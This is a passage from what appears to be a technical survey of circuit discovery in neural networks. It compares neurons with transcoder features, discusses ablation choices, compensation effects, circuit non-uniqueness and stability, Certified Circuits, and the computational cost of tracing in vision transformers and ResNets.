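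The researchers tested whether circuits from the residual replacement model could help correct a known mistake. Photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, so a classifier can learn to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. Using one image per class, the researchers found features for such misleading cues in the circuits for seven ImageNet classes and switched them off. The classifier's score for distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by just 0.1 percentage points. A method that analysed the whole training set for each class reached 0.917. This is good evidence that the circuits contain the features that matter, though a person still had to recognise graffiti as the problem.

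*DifFRACT* also uses interventions to test negative edges. In one graph, a text feature that responds to the word "dog" had many negative edges into features for cats. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog features alone did so once. Doing both produced a cat in 36 per cent of the pictures. Annotators judged the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them. The combined test used weaker settings than the separate ones, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that turning the dog into a cat requires both suppressing the dog features and removing the inhibition of the cat features.

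A second experiment tested whether the edges add information beyond a list of active features. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when prompted for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and varied only how they chose those three. The table gives the percentage of pictures with each outcome, over eight prompts with 30 pictures each.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
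|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| With the three most active | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| With the three most specific to the prompt | 23.3 | 75.8 |
| With the three most often active alongside red | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| With three from the graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

The graph produced the right colour more often than co-activation, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also destroyed fewer objects, though that difference shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points when a vision-language model judged the pictures instead of the annotator. On two other generators, the graph corrected 82 and 66 per cent of the affected pictures, compared with 63 and 41 per cent for co-activation, although only the vision-language model judged those. Knowing the edges seems to help, but how much depends on the generator.

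These interventions are also extreme. They multiply a feature's activation by a negative number (−80 in the colour experiment), which may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. The examples came from a search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, and they show what the method can find but not how often it succeeds.

Yang and colleagues changed features in a version of Gemma whose MLP blocks had already been replaced, and transplanted groups of features from one circuit to another. They describe the results as proof that their circuits are causal, but the evidence applies more directly to the modified model than to Gemma itself. They also compared the answers only by eye. *DifFRACT* replaces only the MLP blocks that contain the features it changes and runs the rest of the generator unaltered.

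### Concept vectors and groups of contributions

Transcoders require a long training run for every model. The *Visual Concept Connectome* (2024) instead replaces single neurons with concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations. It clusters image regions that a layer represents similarly and treats each cluster as a concept. To connect concepts in two layers, it tests whether moving the lower layer's activations towards one concept brings the upper layer's activations closer to the other, and counts how often this happens.

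This method needs no sparse dictionary, and the concepts come with example regions to look at. But a count measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. A concept that helps slightly on every image scores higher than one that helps greatly on half of them, and the scores do not add up to the upper concept's activation.

CODEC, the method in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, applies a sparse autoencoder to each neuron's contribution to the output instead of its activation. The resulting features are groups of neurons that tend to influence the prediction together. A neuron that responds strongly to the sky but doesn't affect the prediction would shape the features of an autoencoder trained on activations, but not these groups. Each group lies within a single layer, so building a circuit would still require a way to connect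 groups across layers.

### Whether neurons are enough

The residual replacement study is the most direct comparison of neurons and features in vision transformers. The researchers traced both kinds of circuit with the same procedure on 1,500 ImageNet images. The table shows faithfulness as a percentage, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
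| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Traced neurons | 26.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| Traced neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Traced features | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Traced features, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Features outperform neurons by a wide margin in all three models. However, some of the neurons' poor performance came from the scores rather than the neurons themselves. With ordinary gradients, the neuron circuits in ViT were barely better than random ones, and correcting the gradients more than doubled their faithfulness.

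The neurons in this comparison also appear to be the individual numbers in the residual stream, since those are what the autoencoders rewrite. Neurons inside an MLP block would be a stronger alternative, because each passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes it more likely to take on a specific role. The numbers in the residual stream don't each pass through such a function, so the network could spread the same information over them in many equivalent ways.

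*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for using MLP neurons as the units of circuits. It reports that circuits of these neurons can be about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, and that roughly a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model matches a verb to its subject. These results are for language models and don't show that the same is true of vision transformers.

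If it were true, neurons would have clear advantages. They need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and an intervention on them is an intervention on the original model. A small circuit of neurons could still be hard to read, because each neuron may be polysemantic. A fair test in vision would trace circuits of MLP neurons and of transcoder features in the same transformer, using the same corrected gradients and the same circuit size. None of these four vision studies makes that comparison.

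## Testing a traced circuit

To test a traced circuit, a researcher disables different parts of the network and measures what happens to the behaviour that the circuit should explain. A full test has five steps:

1. Keep only the circuit, replace every signal outside it, and check that the behaviour survives.
2. Remove only the circuit, leave the rest of the network intact, and check that the behaviour disappears.
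3. Remove the circuit's edges one at a time, and check that each removal matters.
4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with random circuits that have the same number of units or edges in each layer, and check that the traced circuit beats them.
5. Repeat the tests on images that played no part in the tracing.

Step 1 tests whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, step 2 whether it is necessary, and step 3 whether it is minimal, meaning that it has no unneeded parts. A circuit can have one of these properties without the others. In the small network with $p = q = 1$, either input alone keeps $t$ at 2, so the edges from $p$ are sufficient but not necessary. Neurons $a$ and $b$ are necessary, since $t$ falls to 0 without them, but they are not sufficient, since $t$ rises to 5 without $c$.

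Papers define "completeness" differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) it means necessity, so a circuit is complete if the rest of the network can't do the task without it. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) a complete circuit contains every parameter that affects the behaviour, which makes it both necessary and sufficient. Neither sense is closely related to the additive completeness of attribution scores.

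### Strict tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns steps 1 to 3 into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits, all in transformers that process text or symbols. Researchers compiled the weights of two of these transformers from short programs, so their true circuits are known. If a circuit is sufficient, it and the full model should each score higher than the other about half the time. If it is necessary, the model's scores without the circuit should be unrelated to the model's original scores.

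The two compiled circuits passed all three tests. Of the four circuits from trained models, one that continues repeated sequences passed the necessity and minimality tests, and one that completes Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The other two, both from GPT-2 small, failed every test. One completes date ranges, and the other handles indirect object identification (IOI), the task of naming the person who receives an object. In the necessity and sufficiency tests, a failure is more informative than a pass, because a circuit passes when the test detects no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

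To test minimality, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They consider an edge in the original circuit unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than this. They could remove about half of the edges in the date circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, starting with the least important edges, with little effect on faithfulness.

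### Edges that offset each other

Removing edges one at a time can make a circuit look minimal when it isn't. The table shows what happens when we cut edges from $q$ in the small network, with $p = q = 1$.

| Edges removed | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| $q \to a$ | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| $q \to b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each of the two edges looks essential when cut alone, but cutting both leaves the output unchanged. The other six edges also look essential, since cutting any one of them changes $t$. The whole network would therefore pass step 3, although a smaller circuit gives the same output on this input.

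*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several grades of minimality for this reason. The weakest, quasi-minimality, requires that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal breaks it. Local minimality requires that removing any single component breaks the circuit, as in the table. The strongest, cardinal minimality, requires that no smaller circuit passes the test. Checking this directly means searching through combinations of components, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components.

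### Correct output from wrong connections

The circuit in the last row of the table passes step 1 on this input only because two errors cancel at the output. Neuron $a$ is twice as active as in the full network, and $b$ is only a third as active. We can detect these errors by comparing each neuron's activation in the circuit with its activation in the full network. Testing other inputs also helps, because with $p = 0$ and $q = 1$ the circuit outputs 0 instead of 2.

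Tests that keep or remove whole neurons, like NeurFlow's masking test, can't check the edges between them. If a diagram of the small network showed a nonexistent edge from $q$ to $c$, masking neurons would not reveal the mistake. To test an edge, a researcher can replace the signal along that edge alone and measure the neuron that receives it. Replacing the signal that $q$ supposedly sends to $c$ would not change $c$, which would show that the diagram is wrong.

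Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that two components can both be important even though the edge between them is not. They describe testing a chain of edges by patching whole paths from input to output. Causal scrubbing works this way, but it often requires too much compute because there are so many paths.

### Comparing with random circuits

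A random circuit with mostly late-layer units may affect the output quite differently from one with mostly early-layer units. Giving the random circuit as many units in each layer as the traced circuit prevents the traced circuit from scoring better merely because of which layers its units are in. For neurons, it also helps to match their typical activation.

When a traced circuit is a set of edges, the random circuits it is compared with should connect the input to the output. A random set of edges might contain hardly any complete paths, and then almost any traced circuit would beat it. Shi and colleagues avoid this by building their random circuits from random paths. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits beat each of 100 random edge sets of the same size, which rules out luck but may be an easy test.

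Shi and colleagues varied the size of the random circuits. The IOI and date circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges, even though both had failed the strict tests. A circuit can therefore be far better than chance without matching the full model.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

A test's result also depends on what replaces the missing signals. In the small network with $p = q = 1$, setting $c$ to zero raises $t$ from 2 to 5, so $c$ appears strongly inhibitory. If the average of $c$ over the dataset is 2, replacing $c$ with its average changes nothing. Counterfactual ablation uses the value from an altered input, so its result depends on the alteration. If the altered input lacks $p$, $c$ is replaced with 0 and $t$ rises to 5, but if it lacks only $q$, $c$ stays at 2 and appears irrelevant.

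Zero ablation removes everything a unit sends, including the part that is the same for every input, which mean and counterfactual ablation preserve. Miller and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates the proportion of x's among the symbols so far. The model uses one of its edges only for the positions of the symbols, which are the same for every input. This edge is essential under zero ablation but has no effect under counterfactual ablation, because the replacement contains the same positions.

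This explains why ACDC seemed to recover such circuits poorly when it used altered inputs. The earlier comparison judged it against the edges required under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges required under counterfactual ablation as the reference, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly. The two ablations define slightly different tasks, so neither reference circuit is wrong.

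The choice also changes the scores of circuits in trained models. The discoverers of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name survived in the circuit, and reported 87 per cent. They had replaced whole components with averages, but only at certain word positions. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings:

- Replacing edges instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100 per cent at the chosen word positions.
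- Replacing components with activations from altered sentences lowered the score.
- Replacing activations at every word position also lowered it.

A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit's output favours the correct name more strongly than the full model's does. If one sentence scores 150 per cent and another 50, the average is 100 even though the circuit matches the model on neither. Miller and colleagues found large variation between sentences, with a few scoring tens of thousands of per cent. Such scores can occur when the full model's output hardly favours either name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

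Tests that remove a circuit can also give conflicting results, depending on the replacement activations. Shi and colleagues found that replacing activations in the IOI or date circuit with those from altered sentences did more damage than replacing them throughout the model, but this did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that a removal test alone can't establish the quality of a circuit.

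These results all come from language models and compiled transformers, but researchers face the same choice of ablation method with images. Inpainting preserves signals about the background that zero ablation removes. Researchers can report results from both methods to show whether their conclusion depends on the choice.

### When other units compensate

Removing an important component may have little effect on the output because other units change in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in Chinchilla 7B, a language model. Disabling one attention layer caused another to have a larger effect on the output. At middle layers, this increase and a reduction in the effects of MLP blocks together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits. A component that directly contributed 10 to a logit might therefore seem to contribute only 3. Chinchilla's developers had not used dropout,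 a common technique that disables random units during training and had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating units are already active before the ablation. This can happen in the small network. If we remove $p$ while $q$ is 1, neuron $a$ stops adding 2 to the sum inside $t$ and $b$ adds 1 less, but $c$ also stops subtracting 3. These changes cancel, so the output stays at 2 even though no backup unit has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit such as $c$ a counterweight.

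They tested the idea on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers changed the signal from these core neurons in steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$), through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda = 0$), to the value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later unit $r$, which roughly followed a straight line:

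$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The term $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes when the core signal is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how it responds to the signal. A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ opposes the core neurons' signal, and its opposition shrinks as the signal does. Of the 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted the contributions at two steps in between fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). The researchers chose the units for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so units that oppose the signal may be less common elsewhere.

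On this account, zero, mean and counterfactual ablation correspond to different values of $\lambda$, so they trigger different amounts of compensation. Changing a signal in steps can reveal a role that complete removal hides. For example, in the small network, halving $p$ lowers $t$ to 1, whereas removing $p$ leaves $t$ at 2.

We can also uncover a hidden role by holding the other units at their original activations. If we remove $p$ but keep $c$ at 2, $t$ falls to 0. Comparing this with the unrestricted result separates $p$'s effect through $a$ and $b$ from the change in $c$. The evidence for compensation here comes from language models, and these studies don't measure its strength in image classifiers.

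### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained multilayer perceptrons small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork of it by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

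Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by edges that have no effect, but the team reports that preferring the sparsest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

A stricter test of the internal steps did not give a unique answer either. The researchers searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate values of two XOR algorithms. A match was valid only if swapping the neurons' activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

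The problem also appeared in a larger perceptron trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, where the last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a small network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. It isn't clear how far these results extend to ImageNet classifiers, where nobody could check every circuit.

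Méloux and colleagues note that non-uniqueness need not matter if the goal is to predict or control the network. A circuit that lets a researcher correct a mistake is useful even if it is not the only one. Non-uniqueness matters more when someone claims the circuit shows how the network reaches its answer, because another circuit in the network may support a different account equally well.

### Circuits that change with the data

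A circuit can also change when the researcher repeats the trace on slightly different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG and related methods in three language models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times, each time on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original dataset. The average Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this similarity share about 72 per cent of their edges.

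Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Whether an edge passes the threshold can therefore depend on which inputs a small dataset happens to include.

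The method's settings also affect which circuit it finds. On the date task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 10 edges and another gave one with 28. The two circuits shared only three edges, a similarity of 0.086. Yet both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the examples, so there was no reason to prefer either based on error rate.

As with Vi-CD, some of this instability could come from small samples or inaccurate scores rather than from several equally valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 repeated samples. Vi-CD's circuits for the same image class have similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, so they would not clearly meet this standard.

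### Certified Circuits

Certified Circuits, which Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Certified Circuits* at the machine learning conference ICML, is designed to make a circuit stable against small changes in the concept dataset, the set of images that defines the behaviour. It can be added to any existing discovery method:

1. Delete each image at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and run the discovery method on the images that remain.
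2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments), and count how often each component enters the circuit.
3. Include a component if the share of votes for it is reliably above a threshold $\tau$. Exclude it if the share against it is reliably above $\tau$.
4. Abstain if neither share is high enough.

The final circuit contains only the included components. The guarantee covers any change to the concept dataset of up to $r$ images, whether someone adds, removes or replaces them, where

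$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula follows from the chance that the deletion step removes every changed image. If $r$ images have changed, this happens with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and the discovery method then receives the same images as it would have without the changes. The share of votes for a component can therefore fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. A share above $\tau$ stays above one half if $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ is at least $1.5 - \tau$.

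With $\tau = 0.95$, the radius is 5 for $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$ but 0 for $p_{\text{del}} = 0.5$, and a radius of 0 gives no guarantee if the dataset changes. Deleting more images increases the radius but leaves fewer images for the discovery method.

Anani and colleagues state that an included component stays included after any permitted change, but they prove only that it keeps a majority of the votes. Suppose the discovery method always includes a neuron unless a certain new image is present, so the vote on the original images is unanimous. If someone replaces one image with the new one and $p_{\text{del}}$ is 0.6, the neuron enters the circuit only in the 60 per cent of runs that delete the new image. It still has a majority, but Anani and colleagues' method would now abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

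### Results on ResNets and ViT-B/16

The vision experiments certify the selected neurons but not the traced edges between them. For ResNet-101, the discovery method scores 3,840 channels at the outputs of the network's four main stages and keeps the highest-scoring fraction at each stage. The circuit then includes every connection the network has between the selected channels, and no vote tests whether one channel drives another.

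Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 validation images per class. They used $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives a radius of 1. To test a circuit, they set all other channels at the four stages to zero and measured accuracy on images of its class. They used the same images for discovery and for the ImageNet test, then tested the circuits on four shifted datasets:

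- ImageNet-A has natural photographs that researchers selected because they fool classifiers.
- OOD-CV shows objects in unusual settings, poses and weather, and covers only six of the classes.
- ImageNet-C has artificially degraded images, here blurred ones.
- ImageNet-O has objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The table gives ResNet-101's results when the discovery method scores channels by relevance. "Ordinary" means a circuit from the same method without voting. All figures are percentages, and each circuit has the size that gave the highest accuracy on that dataset.

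| Dataset | Full model accuracy | Ordinary circuit accuracy | Certified circuit accuracy | Ordinary channels kept | Certified channels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 | 70.0 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 7 | 60 | 94 | 40.0 | 34.2 |
| OOD-CV | 20 | 73 | 93 | 40.0 | 26.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 57 | 72 | 92 | 70.0 | 41.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 81 | 93 | 98 | 70.0 | 41.7 |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate on every dataset. They also beat circuits built by a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 subsets, so requiring strong agreement helps more than averaging alone. Anani and colleagues examined some of the channels on which the method abstained. For digital watches, many of these responded to hands and wrists, while the included channels responded to watch faces and dials.

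However, high accuracy in this test does not show that a circuit is faithful. A circuit that reproduced ResNet-101's behaviour on ImageNet-A would be right about 7 per cent of the time, not 94. As in the tests of Vi-CD, a circuit that always named its own class would score 100 per cent. ImageNet-O images show objects outside the 1,000 classes, so a score of 98 per cent on them suggests that the circuits favour their own class even when the object is absent. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how much of the improvement comes from this bias.

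The gains also depend on how the discovery method scores channels. When it used activation, certification raised accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent on ImageNet and from 20 to 36 per cent on ImageNet-A. When it used each channel's rank, certification raised accuracy from 81 to 82 per cent on ImageNet and from 24 to 28 per cent on ImageNet-A.

For ViT-B/16, the researchers chose among the 768 outputs that the MLP in each of the 12 blocks adds to the residual stream, not among the MLP's hidden neurons. The best accuracy of the certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points on each of the five datasets. The largest gains from certification were on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV, where the certified circuits were also smaller. Certification therefore improved accuracy much less in this transformer than in ResNet-101.

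A radius of 1 is a modest guarantee. With 50 images per class, a deletion rate of 0.99 raises the radius to 59, but it leaves an average of half an image per run, and the circuits become much worse. With 1,000 images per class, the ResNet-101 circuits with a radius of 59 outperformed the ordinary circuits on all five datasets.

The researchers also repeated certification 40 times with different random deletions, and circuits for the same class had an average similarity of 0.973. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough to produce stable votes, but all 40 repetitions used the same images. In a harder test, the researchers found new circuits from each shifted dataset and compared them with the ImageNet circuits. The certified circuits generally overlapped more than the ordinary ones, although the overlap varied widely between classes on ImageNet-O.

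### Results on GPT-2

In the language experiments, Anani and colleagues certified edges. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small for the IOI task, a harder version of IOI, and the date task, then tested the circuits on new sentences. The certified and ordinary circuits were all 100 per cent accurate on sentences like those used for discovery. The certified circuits kept 12.9 per cent of the edges for IOI, compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary ones, 12.5 compared with 20 per cent for the harder version, and 1 compared with 4 per cent for dates.

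With distracting text added, the certified circuit was 91 per cent accurate on the harder IOI task, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary circuit, which had almost the same number of edges. On the other two tasks, the circuits differed by at most one percentage point. These figures use the best-performing certification settings for each task. They show that certification can handle edges, and one could apply it in the same way to a vision method such as Vi-CD.

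### Stable but incorrect circuits

Voting can't correct an error that the discovery method makes on every subset. If nearly all the photographs of crocodiles show water, a channel for water may receive almost every vote, and replacing a few photographs will not remove it. The same applies to scoring errors. In the small network, a method that ignores inhibition would leave out $c$ every time, so Certified Circuits would exclude $c$ by a unanimous vote.

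## What tracing costs as networks grow

Certified Circuits runs a discovery method 1,000 times to produce one circuit, so it is practical only when each run is fast. How long a run takes depends on the number of candidate edges and the computation each edge requires. Even when runs are fast, pruning at every layer discards part of the contribution that the circuit should explain, and someone still has to work out what the remaining units mean.

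### Counting candidate edges

Each of ViT-B's 12 MLP blocks has 3,072 neurons, so there are about 9.4 million neuron pairs between any two blocks. The model has 11 pairs of neighbouring blocks and 66 pairs of blocks in total:

$$11\times 3{,}072^2\approx 104\text{ million},\qquad 66\times 3{,}072^2\approx 623\text{ million}.$$

The larger figure, about seven times the number of weights in the model, applies to a transformer because the residual stream connects each block to all later ones. It can exceed the number of weights because the virtual weight between two neurons is a product of weights that both neurons also use for their other connections. Neither figure includes the attention heads, and in both a neuron counts as one unit across all patches.

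The number of neuron pairs grows faster than the number of weights. ViT-L, the next size up from ViT-B, has 24 blocks of 4,096 MLP neurons. It has about 3.5 times as many weights as ViT-B but 7.4 times as many neuron pairs (4.6 billion). If the units are whole heads and MLP blocks, with the shared attention-input node of Żukowska and colleagues, the number of edges rises from 2,041 in ViT-B to 10,225 in ViT-L.

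Treating each position as a separate unit multiplies the count again. A channel with a 14 × 14 map has 196 positions, so one pair of channels becomes $196^2 = 38{,}416$ pairs of units. Two layers of 512 channels, such as InceptionV1's mixed4b and mixed4c, then have about 10 billion pairs if every position in one layer can affect every position in the next. The full multiplier applies to attention, or to a trace that treats many convolutions as one step. A single 5 × 5 convolution connects only 4,096 of the 38,416 position pairs, which reduces the total to about 1.1 billion.

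Storage depends on whether the researcher averages the scores. At four bytes each, average scores for ViT-B's 623 million neuron pairs take up 2.5 GB. But averaging creates false paths like the one from headlights to cats. Keeping separate scores for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 125 TB.

### Forward and backward passes

One pass can score thousands of edges, so tracing can take far fewer passes than there are edges. Ablating one neuron and running the network forward shows its effect on every later neuron. Running backward from one neuron gives every earlier neuron's contribution to it. A backward pass that computes gradients for activations but not weights takes about as much computation as a forward pass. Ablation therefore takes less computation than gradients when there are fewer sources than targets, and more when there are fewer targets.

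| Scores wanted for MLP neurons in ViT-B | Forward passes with ablation | Backward passes with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron in the first block to all later neurons | 1 | 33,792 |
| All earlier neurons to one neuron in the last block | 33,792 | 1 |
| All neurons to one logit | 36,864 | 1 |
| All pairs of neurons in different blocks | 33,792 | 33,792 |

These figures are for one image, and both methods also need one ordinary run of the model. To score only the direct edge between two neurons, a researcher holds the components between them at their original outputs, which doesn't change the number of passes.

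The two methods also differ in what they show about positions. Ablating a whole channel shows the change at each position of a later channel, while a backward pass from a channel's total shows the contribution of each position in an earlier channel. To find where 512 target channels change, ablation needs one pass for each source channel, while gradients need one for each position in each target channel, or 100,352 on a 14 × 14 map. Gradients have the advantage for finding which source positions matter.

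If a graphics processor can run 1,000 single-image passes per second, scoring all 623 million neuron pairs in ViT-B on 128 images would take 72 minutes with activation times gradient and 12 hours with ten-step integrated gradients. This is feasible on one machine, though the gradients may be poor estimates of the real effects.

Sequential pruning takes far more computation because the result of each test determines the starting point for the next, so one pass tests only one edge. At the same speed, testing each of Vi-CD's 2,041 edges once on 128 images would take 4.4 minutes, but testing ViT-B's 623 million neuron pairs would take two and a half years. Even for heads and MLP blocks, finding one circuit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take three days, and finding 20 per class, as in the test of repeated runs, would take two months. Żukowska and colleagues list computation as a practical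 limitation and leave the largest transformers to future work.

A forward trace can save time by reusing scores. When Kwon and colleagues trace several circuits through the same image, different starting neurons often lead to the same later neuron. That neuron's outgoing scores don't depend on where the trace began, so they only need to be computed once. ResNet-50's blocks output 15,104 channels in total, and 13,056 of these feed into a later block. One image therefore never needs more than 13,056 ablations, however many circuits the method finds. Looser thresholds bring in more neurons, which moves the number of ablations closer to this limit.

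*DifFRACT* needs one backward pass per target, up to a limit of 1,000. Running all 1,000 takes about 40 minutes on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, so explaining a whole picture would take many graphs.

### What repeated pruning removes

Suppose a trace goes back through 12 layers, and each step keeps the edges that carry 90 per cent of the remaining contribution. At the end,

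$$0.9^{12}\approx 0.28,$$

so the circuit accounts for only 28 per cent of the original contribution. To keep 90 per cent overall, each step would have to keep 99.1 per cent.

This calculation assumes that all contributions have the same sign and that every route passes through all 12 steps, but many routes in a transformer are shorter. For example, a signal that goes straight from the third block to the logits crosses a single edge, so a trace that allows such edges can drop it at only one step.

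Opposite signs can make the loss much larger. In the small network, the contributions of +2, +3 and −3 have a gross total of 8 and a net total of 2. Discarding 10 per cent of the gross total, all from the positive side, lowers the output from 2 to 1.2, a loss of 40 per cent in one step. The loss grows as the contributions cancel more, so if the gross total were six times the net instead of four times, discarding the same share would lower the output by 60 per cent.

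One way to limit this loss is to prune only after the graph is complete, based on influence on the final target. *DifFRACT* adds up the strength of all the paths from each node to the target. Within each stream, it keeps the smallest set of features and inputs that accounts for 80 per cent of this influence, along with all the error nodes. It then keeps the edges that account for 98 per cent of what is left. This cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about ten, and raises the average relative error of the sum by about four percentage points. Because pruning happens only at the end, the losses don't multiply with depth, but the method has to build the larger graph first.

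Keeping a fixed number of predecessors limits the size of the graph without limiting the number of paths. If each unit keeps five predecessors for 12 steps, there are

$$5^{12}\approx 244\text{ million}$$

paths. This assumes that every unit keeps exactly five and that each edge goes back one layer. If all the units in a layer keep the same five predecessors, the graph has just 60 units and 280 edges below the logit. If they share as few as possible in ViT-B, the trace could include every neuron in a layer by the fifth step, and the finished graph would have about 25,000 units and 111,000 edges. The number of paths is the same in both cases, because there are still five choices at each step. A diagram with 280 edges may be readable, but nobody could check each of its paths separately.

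### Which circuit problems are hard

Some circuit problems become unmanageable as networks grow, even with faster hardware. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies circuit problems in multilayer perceptrons by tractability, with single neurons as units.

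The basic problem Adolfi and colleagues study is finding a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one input. This problem is NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit quickly shows whether it works, but no known method finds one quickly in every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because checking a proposed circuit could then require trying them all. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a dataset but fail elsewhere.

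| Problem | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Harder: $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons to patch so that the output matches another input's | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
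| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Tractable | Unknown |
| Find a quasi-minimal set of neurons to patch | Tractable | Unknown |
| Find neurons active on one set of images and not on another | Tractable | Unknown |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Méloux and colleagues counted the sufficient circuits in their tiny XOR networks, but this counting is also intractable in general.

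Finding circuits remains hard even when the depth of the network or the size of the circuit is limited. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. The same holds for three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally fail or run slowly.

A quasi-minimal circuit is much easier to find, because it needs only one neuron whose removal breaks it. The search orders the neurons and tests removing different numbers of them from the front of the list. The circuit works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. Halving the range after each test finds such a point among ViT-B's 36,864 MLP neurons in 16 tests. However, if the first neuron on the list is indispensable, the search returns the whole network. Putting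 the neurons with the smallest gradient-based scores first makes a small circuit more likely.

Stronger guarantees take more tests. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the number of tests in a single pass that tries to remove each component is proportional to the number of components. Repeating the pass until no single component can be removed can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of components, which is 1.4 billion for ViT-B's MLP neurons.

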